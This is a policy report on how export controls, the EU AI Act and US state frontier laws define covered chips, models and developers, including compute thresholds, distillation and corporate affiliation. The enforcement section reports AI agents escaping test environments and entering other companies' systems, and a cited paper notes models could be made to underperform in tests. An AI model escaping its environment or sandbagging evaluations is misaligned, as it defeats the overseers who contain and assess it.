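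The case for letting the sales continue was that BIS had set thresholds instead of banning all AI chips, which implied that China could buy the weaker ones. Chips just below the thresholds may still have been too powerful, but that is an objection to where BIS set the thresholds.

The government responded to redesigned chips by changing the rule. In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around a threshold to enable AI work, she would restrict it as soon as the next day. The government did not restrict the H20 until April 2025, when it told Nvidia that the H20 and any other chip with equivalent memory or link speed needed a licence. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. That summer the government changed course and agreed to license sales.

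### The rules now in force

In January 2026 BIS loosened the limits with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Applications to export Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and weaker ones to China get a case-by-case review instead of a presumption of refusal. The chip's TPP must be below 21,000, according to JD Supra (2026), and BIS also limited memory speed to 6,500 gigabytes a second. The new TPP limit is almost nine times the H20's TPP. Nvidia no longer needs to weaken an H200 to sell it in China, although its newer Blackwell chips are above the limit.

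The conditions go beyond the chip's performance. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before export, and China may receive no more than half the quantity sold to American customers. The Korea Herald's *US approves Nvidia H200 exports to China with some conditions* reports that buyers must show adequate security procedures and may not use the chips for military purposes. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the milder policy applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse an application to send an identical H200 to China from another country.

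Laboratory tests can measure a chip's speed, but not how its buyer will use it. Limits per customer raise the ownership problem again, because they need a rule for adding up purchases by related companies. PC Gamer reported that the US government might cap each Chinese customer at 75,000 chips, counting AMD's and Nvidia's together, and suggested that buyers could get round the cap if Chinese authorities helped hide their identities.

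A senior Commerce official told Congress on 14 July 2026 that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China also required import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent were receiving their first deliveries, but that most of the chips the United States had licensed for them, thought to be up to 100,000 for each company, had to stay outside mainland China.

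### Renting chips instead of buying them

A Chinese company could use chips without owning them by renting computing time in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore whose owner had bought the chips legally. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it didn't expressly mention renting.

The BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will give a company with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent access to computing power with a combined TPP of more than 12 million. That equals about 750 H100s, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). If a centre takes on such a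 customer later, its owner or operator needs a licence then, even for chips already installed.

The counting rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, meaning those that share computing resources or workloads (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026), so a customer can't avoid the threshold by spreading one training run over several connected sites. But it may still be able to rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers, for example to run finished models for different groups of users.

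The rule also has a purpose test, which exempts commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to online shoppers. The same chips can train a language model, so a data centre operator that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is computing. BIS expects exporters to keep records of the operator's checks on its customers and to treat missing information as a red flag. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that exporting chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now generally requires a licence too, with exceptions that depend largely on who receives the chips.

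BIS maintains that its 2023 rule has always covered renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this claim with open disbelief, since companies had built data centres believing that renting was legal. The words "for an entity" can support BIS's reading, because an operator may well buy chips for a particular tenant. But BIS also calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and an extension would hardly be necessary if the existing controls already covered renting.

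In the same rule, BIS replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the text, following an executive order. The renaming did not change which chips the rule covers, because the regulations identify chips by measured performance.

### Identifiers that survive a change of name

Shipping has another way to deal with renaming. Owners often rename a ship, sell it or register it under another country's flag, so the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, runs a scheme that gives each vessel a seven-digit number. Larger merchant ships have had to carry one since 1996. The number stays with the hull for life, and nobody may give it to another ship. An inspector can use it to look up the vessel's history without knowing its earlier names.

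Smugglers have sometimes defeated the scheme by getting a second number for an old ship under a false identity. This takes more work than repainting a name, and an investigator can check the ship's structure against its construction records.

A manufacturer can give each chip a number that, like a ship's, can stay the same when the chip changes hands. A draft treaty on superintelligence would have governments register chips. Inspectors couldn't tell from the number alone where a chip is or who is renting it, so they would also need reports of transfers and access to data centres.

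Companies are harder to track with an identification number. The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial firms use, stays with a company when it changes its name, and its database can record the parent company. An exporter could use it to connect a renamed customer with an old entry on the Entity List. But each code identifies one legal entity, and founders can create a new entity by filing some forms. As a new company, Nettrix would have received its own code, which would not have linked it to Sugon.

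## The EU AI Act: when a changed model is still the same model

Developers keep changing an AI model after its first large training run. They fine-tune it, shrink it into cheaper versions and update it for years, and their customers adapt it for their own products. The EU AI Act places duties on whoever provides a model, so the regulator has to know whether a changed model is still the same model and which company is responsible for it.

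The Act does not say when a modified model becomes a new one. The most detailed answers are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, two weeks before those obligations began to apply. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it has said it will follow the guidelines when it does.

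### A number as evidence of generality

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model depends on "significant generality", which is hard for a developer to measure. The Commission decided it could not list the abilities a model needs to qualify, so it chose an indicative criterion instead. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate either text or speech, or images or video from a text prompt.

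The figure is based on a passage in the Act's preamble that associates generality with at least a billion parameters. The Commission estimated that training eight models of roughly that size took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP each.

The criterion is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to transcribe speech meets it but isn't general-purpose if it can do nothing else, while a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose if it turns out to be competent at many tasks. Nvidia could take a chip out of the American licence rule by bringing one number below the limit, but a developer who trims a training run to 9 × 10²² FLOP has only removed one piece of evidence. The drawback is that small developers near the threshold can't tell from training compute alone whether their models are general-purpose.

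### Who answers for the model

The provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. A company that hires a contractor to train its model is therefore the provider, and a website that hosts another company's model is not. If a consortium commissions a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider.

A developer can still have duties under the Act when it sells its model outside the EU. If an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian customer, who builds it into a product and sells that product in Germany, the developer is still the provider unless it has clearly ruled out use in the EU. If it has, the customer becomes the provider, so one of the two companies always has the duties.

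Models that a company keeps for itself are harder to classify. The Act's definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. An unreleased model that writes much of the code for a commercial product could well be covered, although the guidelines do not discuss that case.

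### The presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

The strictest duties fall on providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The usual legal test is whether the model's capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that they do if the total training compute across all the stages that count exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. US state laws on frontier developers use a threshold ten times higher.

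A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Developers have to reserve chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the large training run starts and to keep tracking it afterwards.

Article 52 lets the provider contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. The provider must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, that its model exceptionally does not carry systemic risk. The duties continue to apply while the Commission decides. The provider can't rely on its own safety measures, because the Commission regards those as managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end, but the provider must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially.

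The Commission treats "most advanced" as a level of ability that changes over time, so a provider whose model is only just above 10²⁵ FLOP should find the presumption easier to rebut as the leading models improve.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. This makes redesigning a model to fall below the threshold a less reliable way to avoid the obligations. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

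### One model from the first large run onwards

The Commission defines a model broadly because developers constantly retrain, compress and merge their models. In its view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider or on its behalf belongs to the same model, whether before or after release. The invented Firm A would therefore have to add the compute used for its "refinement" of Model 6 to Model 6's total, whatever name it sold the result under.

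Further training by the original provider doesn't create a new model, however much computation it uses. As Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out, the Commission's compute test for modified models applies only to other companies. Under SALT II's 5 percent rule, by contrast, a missile that had changed enough counted as a new type, because the treaty restricted new types. The AI Act's duties last as long as the model does, so the provider remains bound by them when an updated model counts as the same one.

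The lifecycle rule would be a poor fit for a pledge like Firm A's, because even a greatly improved Model 6 would still count as Model 6.

The rule also seems to give updated older models an odd advantage over new ones within the EU. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this deadline to the model's entire lifecycle. A provider that updated an early 2025 model in 2026 seems to have kept the later deadline, while a competitor that released a new model had to comply at once.

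### What goes into the sum

Suppose a provider trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. By a rule of thumb that the Commission accepts for many language models, this takes 6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 8 × 10¹² = 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 4 percent below the presumption's threshold of 10²⁵. Post-training then adds 10²⁴ FLOP that count towards the threshold, bringing the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵, which is 6 percent above it. If the provider had planned the post-training from the start, its first estimate should have included it, and the two-week notification period began at that estimate. If it decided on the post-training later, the period began when it knew that the total would exceed 10²⁵.

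The sum might also cross the threshold after release. According to the Act's preamble, cumulative compute "includes" compute used to improve a model "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that later updates do not count. The Commission tells providers to keep counting throughout the model's lifecycle. Its reading is defensible, because "includes" need not mean "is limited to", but the Court of Justice might disagree.

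An annex to the guidelines gives examples of what counts towards the 10²⁵ figure:

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including data the provider later throws away | yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the provider merges into this one or uses as its starting point | yes |
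| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | no |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | no |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score outputs during reinforcement learning | no |
| Testing the finished model | no |
| Exploratory research and failed data experiments that contribute only lessons for the researchers | no |

Synthetic data is material that one model generates for training another. A model with 200 billion parameters performs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token, so writing a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the provider keeps only the best tenth of this text, it still has to count all of that compute, because it needed the rest of the text to select the best.

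The largest omission concerns distillation. If a teacher model generates private training text for a student model, the provider counts the computation used to generate the text but not the computation used to train the teacher. For a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, generating a trillion tokens would add less than half a percent of that amount to the student's total. The Commission doesn't explain the exclusion, plausibly because one teacher can have dozens of students, and counting its training each time would put even very small models above the threshold. But excluding it means the total understates how much computation contributed to the student's abilities.

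The lifecycle rule may partly make up for this. If the Commission regards a student as a further development of the teacher by the same provider, the student is part of the teacher's lifecycle and shares the teacher's classification, even if its own compute total is low. The guidelines mention distillation as one reason for defining "model" broadly, but they don't explicitly say that a student and its teacher are the same model.

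The computation used in an exploratory run counts if the provider uses the run's parameters in the final model, but not if researchers only learn from it that a method works. An inspector who saw only the chips' activity could not distinguish the two cases and would need the provider's records of how it used the output.

### How accurate the count is

Providers can estimate compute from the model's size and training data, as in the example, or from hardware use. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take a little over three weeks to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 5.6 million chip-hours. Each operation counts once regardless of numerical precision, unlike in the American chip rule. The two methods use different records, so officials can compare their results.

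The Commission accepts an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have used anything from 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 1.25 × 10²⁵, so a 4 percent margin is too small to show that it stayed below the 10²⁵ threshold. American analysts had the same problem with the Soviet SS-13 missile, but it is less serious here because the provider has its own training logs and can refine the estimate afterwards, and the Commission can demand the information.

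### When another company changes the model

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model with 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third is about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that uses more than this to modify the model becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and has to notify the Commission. If the original model does not carry systemic risk, the modifier has to document only its changes.

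The threshold is a proportion because training on the same amount of text takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed amount of compute would cover fairly minor changes to large models and miss thorough retraining of small ones. The European Commission expects that a modification using a third of the original compute will change a model significantly, but it cites no experiments to support the figure. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

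Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier can't find or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other general-purpose model. The model in the example used 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP before its post-training. A third of that is 3.2 × 10²⁴, but a customer who couldn't find or estimate the figure would have to use 3.3 × 10²², which is almost a hundred times lower. The original developer's secrecy therefore creates work for its customers and gives them a reason to ask for the figure.

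The consequences of the same training can also depend on who does it. If the provider uses 10²⁴ FLOP for post-training, the model in the example passes 10²⁵. If an independent customer does the same after release, it normally doesn't become a provider, because it has used only about a tenth of the original compute. The original provider doesn't have to count that compute either, because the training wasn't done on its behalf. The resulting model may be equally capable in both cases. The Commission could still find that the customer had changed the model significantly, because the one-third figure is only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, notes that this is assessed case by case.

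The guidelines also do not specify when a sister company acts on the provider's behalf, or whether modifications by several companies in succession are counted together. It is also unclear who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the provider's online service, though the answer may depend on who controls the parameters.

### Predictions of "avoision"

A month before the guidelines appeared, *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examined how companies might reduce their duties under the Act without breaking it. The paper uses the word "avoision" for conduct between lawful avoidance and evasion that complies with the letter of the law, defeats its purpose and benefits the company. It describes three ways a company can do this, which are to move outside the Act's scope, fit into an exemption, or move into a class with lighter duties. It cites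 Japan as a precedent for the use of exemptions, because Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in international whaling rules.

The paper consists mostly of predictions. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little evidence of avoision under such a new law and that courts might reject some of the readings they describe. They also accept that loopholes can encourage useful innovation. For example, a smaller model that matches a larger one is worth building even if nobody regulates either.

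The guidelines weaken the argument about scope, at least for general-purpose models. Yew and colleagues expected companies to distance their AI from the EU market while still earning money there. The Commission's rule on models supplied through foreign customers makes this harder. The guidelines deal only with models, so they don't affect the separate argument that companies could present AI systems as ordinary software or as merely advising a human.

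The Act lets providers of most models released under a free and open-source licence skip some of the documentation, but Yew and colleagues objected that it does not define such a licence. The Commission has since defined one, excluding licences that forbid commercial use or require special permission above a certain number of users. A model that people can use only on the provider's paid platform does not qualify for the exemption either. A company could still publish a properly licensed model that hardly anyone can afford to run. The paper's concern about the exemption for scientific research also largely stands, because the guidelines contain little about it.

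The prediction about lighter classes holds up best. Yew and colleagues named distillation as a way for capable models to stay below 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission then chose not to count the compute used to train the teacher model. Yew and colleagues also suggested that developers who spread training over many devices might plausibly claim not to know the total compute. This is less convincing now that the Commission expects a documented estimate whichever method the developer uses. They also warned that developers could choose flattering benchmarks or make a model underperform in tests. Either tactic could affect a rebuttal, where the provider supplies the test results, but not the presumption, which depends on compute.

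### Is training compute still a useful measure?

Even an exact count of training operations may be a poor measure of what a model can do if much of its ability comes from elsewhere. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that capability increasingly depends on inference, the computation a model performs while answering, and on the tools around the model. The paper suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that computes more when used. It concludes that the claim that training compute determines capability is "empirically false at the frontier".

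The figures are illustrative, not measured, and the evidence is mostly earlier literature. The figures show how a threshold could miss a capable model, but not how often this happens. Ansari also says the EU threshold does not address inference. This is not quite right, because generating private synthetic data is inference and the provider has to count it. The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, however little computation went into training it.

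EU governments have mostly complained of the opposite, that the threshold covers too many models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their companies. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ FLOP within months. A higher threshold would exempt models that have fallen behind the frontier, but it would also miss more of the efficient models that worry Ansari, so no single threshold can solve both problems.

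The Commission can itself change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. An internal note listed a review as a priority for 2026 but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This seems the wrong order if the main concern is capable models below the threshold, since the Commission would use those criteria to designate them. In September, Ansari still listed 10²⁵ as the threshold in force.

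The best argument for using compute is that a developer knows it before the model exists. Capability tests can't be run until there is a model, and a developer may be able to influence the results. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but values it because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can readily estimate. Ansari also supports keeping the thresholds as a first filter to help regulators decide where to look more closely.

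A compute threshold can work as a filter despite its errors if something else corrects them. Rebuttal works for models that the threshold wrongly includes, because their providers have a strong reason to come forward. The Commission has to use designation to cover models that the threshold wrongly leaves out. This is harder because the threshold does not require their providers to notify anyone, so the Commission has to find the models itself or rely on its scientific panel.

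### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce the duties during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the evaluations can take place before a model's release. The amendments that took effect in July delayed many rules for high-risk systems but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

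The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One went to developers, including some of the most advanced, and covered security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

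On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped their test environments and entered other companies' systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, which happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said formal investigations were possible. The questions made public so far are not about how the companies count training compute or when a modified model becomes a new one.

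## US laws on frontier developers: covering the company and its affiliates

Laws in California, New York and Illinois start by defining which developers are covered, whereas under the EU AI Act officials first establish whether a model is covered and then who provides it. The three states place duties on every "frontier developer", meaning an organisation that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Heavier duties fall on a "large frontier developer", which, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are the companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that are under common control with it. A rich company therefore can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary, though it may be able to do so by giving up control of that subsidiary.

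### Three laws with nearly the same definitions

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the original bill covered a model only if its training both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. The amendment replaced this test with California's two tiers. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

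Without the cost test, a model can no longer be exempt just because its developer paid less for computing. At half their peak speed, H100 chips need about 56 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $112 million, which is enough to meet the old test. At $1.50, it costs $84 million, and the same model would have been exempt.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which goes further than the other two laws by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028.

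The table compares the enacted texts, using the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and AGORA's archive copy of *California SB 53* (2025).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | more than 10²⁶ operations | same | same |
| Later training by the developer | counts | counts | counts |
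| Coverage before training ends | yes, if the developer intends to use enough compute | same | yes, but intention not mentioned |
| Large developer | revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | same | same |
| Group "acting in concert" counts as one person | not in the act's definitions | yes | yes |
| University exemption | none | academic research at accredited New York institutions | none |
| Clause on distilled models | none | none | none |

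New York exempts universities, to the extent that they are doing academic research, and Empire AI, a research computing consortium. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out that California has no equivalent to the university exemption. That exemption will rarely matter while a covered run costs around $100 million, but a company might try to benefit from it by training a model jointly with a university. The exemption protects only the university, so the company would still have to show that it had not itself initiated the training.

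### Which operations count

All three laws count integer as well as floating-point operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. The total includes operations used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks.

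As in the EU, later training can therefore take a model over the threshold, but a developer that splits this training between two versions may stay below it. For example, a developer could pre-train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, then use 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to make a version for programming and the same amount to make one for medicine. Both versions would end at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so neither would be a frontier model. Spending all 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of later training on a single version would bring it to 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold.

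The state laws are much less detailed than the European Commission's guidelines on which compute counts toward the threshold. They don't mention synthetic data, abandoned runs or the auxiliary models that score outputs, and they have no rule for distillation. A student model trained from scratch with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is at a twentieth of the threshold, however large its teacher was. If the same company trained a teacher above the threshold, it is a frontier developer, but its main duties apply only to its frontier models, which don't include the student. A compressed copy of the teacher is a harder case because its developer has arguably modified a preceding model, which would add the teacher's whole training run to the total.

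### From the first day of training

The California and New York laws cover anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A developer that starts a planned run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is covered from the first day. If it planned to use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP but decides halfway through to continue to 1.2 × 10²⁶, it is covered once it makes that decision. This adds a purpose criterion to the threshold, but the developer's intent leaves evidence because somebody has to reserve the chips.

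Illinois left out the words about use and intention. Its law covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, which it defines as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer in the middle of a run could argue that no frontier model exists yet. A court might well reject this argument, because it would leave the words about initiating training with almost no effect. This matters because a large developer may not develop a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement on file.

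All three laws add up the revenue of affiliates, but none expressly adds up their compute. This matters when affiliates share the training of a model. Suppose one company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and its sister company continues the training with another 4 × 10²⁵. The model's total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is above the 10²⁶ threshold, but neither company has used 10²⁶ FLOP itself, which California's definition seems to require.

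The New York and Illinois laws define a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", so the two sister companies may count as a single developer. California's SB 53 has no such phrase in its definitions. A California court could still decide that the sister that planned the whole project had initiated the training of a frontier model, but it would have to infer this from the law's purpose.

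### A small laboratory with a rich parent

Larch, a hypothetical laboratory, has $50 million in revenue, and its parent company has $2 billion. Larch trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and offers it in all three states. Its own revenue is a tenth of the amount needed to count as large, but each law also counts its parent's revenue. The combined $2.05 billion makes Larch a large frontier developer under all three laws.

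Larch must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that its models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models. In New York and Illinois it must file a statement of who owns it, and from 2028 it must have the audit Illinois requires.

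The affiliate test depends on control, and none of the laws sets a percentage of ownership that counts as control. The test is therefore harder to avoid than the Entity List's 50 percent ownership rule, but also less predictable. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns that affiliates could include major investors. If a technology company with $2 billion in revenue held 30 percent of Larch, determining whether Larch counted as large would require reading the shareholder agreements.

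### The same laboratory without its parent

Now suppose the parent gives its shares in Larch to a wide group of investors, none of whom controls both companies. Larch keeps its staff, chips and model, but the revenue counted under the laws falls to $50 million, so it becomes an ordinary frontier developer.

Larch would still have to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and it could not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It would also have to produce a transparency report, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as high-level. In the enacted laws this report has seven items, including the model's release date, the languages it supports and its intended uses. Larch would no longer have to provide the framework, the summaries of risk assessments or the audit. New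 York and Illinois would not fine it for failing to report an incident, because their civil penalties for this, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, apply only to large developers.

The revenue test also leaves the timing of affiliation unclear. It uses revenue from the preceding calendar year but doesn't specify when a company must have been an affiliate. If the separation happened in December 2027, Larch could argue in January 2028 that its former parent is no longer an affiliate and that only its own $50 million counts. A regulator could answer that the two companies were affiliates in 2027, so Larch remains a large frontier developer until the end of 2028. The wording permits both readings, though the second would make a quick separation less attractive.

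A laboratory can also be rich without having revenue, because money from investors isn't revenue. If investors put $5 billion into an independent Larch, it could train several models above the threshold without counting as large, as long as it hadn't sold anything. SB 53 describes the category as meant for "well-resourced" developers, in a clause that requires the state to review the definitions every year.

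The legislature created the lighter tier deliberately. It wrote in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and acknowledged that such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks that call for further legislation. A start-up that benefits from the lighter tier is therefore not evading the law. But the revenue test doesn't establish that a company is behind the frontier, since Larch's model is equally capable before and after the separation.

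### A company that buys the finished model

In the third case, a bank with $30 billion in revenue buys Larch's model outright and offers it to its customers. The bank has not trained any models, so it is not a frontier developer in any of the three states, despite its revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms this for companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them.

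Larch would normally have to publish a transparency report at the time of the sale, because making a model available to someone else for use or copying counts as deploying it. The exception is when the main purpose is to let the recipient develop or evaluate the model. It is less clear who must report an incident that happens after the sale. The duty covers a frontier developer's own models, and Larch could say that this one now belongs to the bank. The EU's rule on models supplied through foreign customers avoids this gap by treating the customer as the provider if the original developer is not.

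If the bank fine-tunes the model with 10²⁴ FLOP, it remains outside the California and New York laws, which require it to have used the 10²⁶ operations itself. Its status under the Illinois law is less clear, again because of the words that law omits. The bank is training a model whose total compute includes the original run, so the law, read literally, might make it a frontier developer, and its revenue would make it a large one. The legislature seems unlikely to have intended this result for a modification that used half a percent of the original compute.

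| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch, owned by the parent | large frontier developer | large frontier developer | large frontier developer |
| Larch, after separation | frontier developer | frontier developer | frontier developer |
| Bank that buys the model | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Bank that also fine-tunes it | not covered | not covered | unclear |

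If the bank instead bought Larch itself, Larch would have an affiliate with $30 billion in revenue and would become a large developer again.

### Regulating the company or the model

Under the state laws, the compute spent on a model determines which companies are covered, and a company's size determines how much it has to do. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that rules for frontier AI should depend mainly on the characteristics of the developer rather than those of each model.

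A good argument for regulating the organisation is that it controls much of what a regulator cares about, such as how its models are protected from theft and how they are used before release. A duty on the organisation also continues when the organisation retrains, merges or distils a model, so officials don't have to decide each time whether the result is a new one. The rules would apply to the two versions that each stopped at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they covered the organisation that made them.

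The result for Larch depends on which characteristic the law uses. A revenue test would still fail after the separation, as it does now. Annual spending on AI would be a better test, because a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $225 million at $2 a chip-hour, whoever pays for it. A spending threshold of $100 million would keep the independent Larch covered, but one of $1 billion might not. The bank would be covered only if it spent enough on AI itself, and the law would need to state whether buying a finished model counts as AI spending.

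A model-based trigger would treat Larch the same before and after the separation. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is equally dangerous whoever owns the laboratory, so the size of the owner's business seems irrelevant. Such a trigger could also apply to the bank if legislators placed duties on whoever controls the model. But a trigger based on training compute would still not cover the distilled student, and one based on capability tests can't apply until there is a model to test.

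*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the governor before SB 53 passed, distinguishes thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's measured capabilities and risks, and its effects in use. By default, it recommends choosing the kind that fits the law's purpose. For example, a revenue threshold makes sense for protecting start-ups, while a law against dangerous capabilities should use tests of those capabilities.

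They caution against general measures of company size such as headcount. DeepSeek showed that a small company can build an influential and possibly risky model, while a large company from another industry may only be experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids the second problem, because a retailer with $50 billion in revenue is not covered until it trains a model above the compute threshold. It does not avoid the first, as the independent Larch shows.

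Bommasani and colleagues don't want legislators to rely on training compute alone either. They suggest using it, if at all, as a simple first filter to find developers to examine more closely. The three state laws give compute a larger role, because a developer below 10²⁶ FLOP has no duties under them, whatever its model can do. Illinois and California encourage, but do not require, developers to report serious incidents involving foundation models that are not frontier models.

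Of the four kinds of threshold, only the kind based on effects would clearly cover the bank. If the bank offered the model to 50 million customers, a rule based on the number of users would apply even though the bank had trained nothing. Bommasani and colleagues find such thresholds promising but note that a developer may not know how many people use its model, especially if it has published the parameters. They also recommend that governments be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

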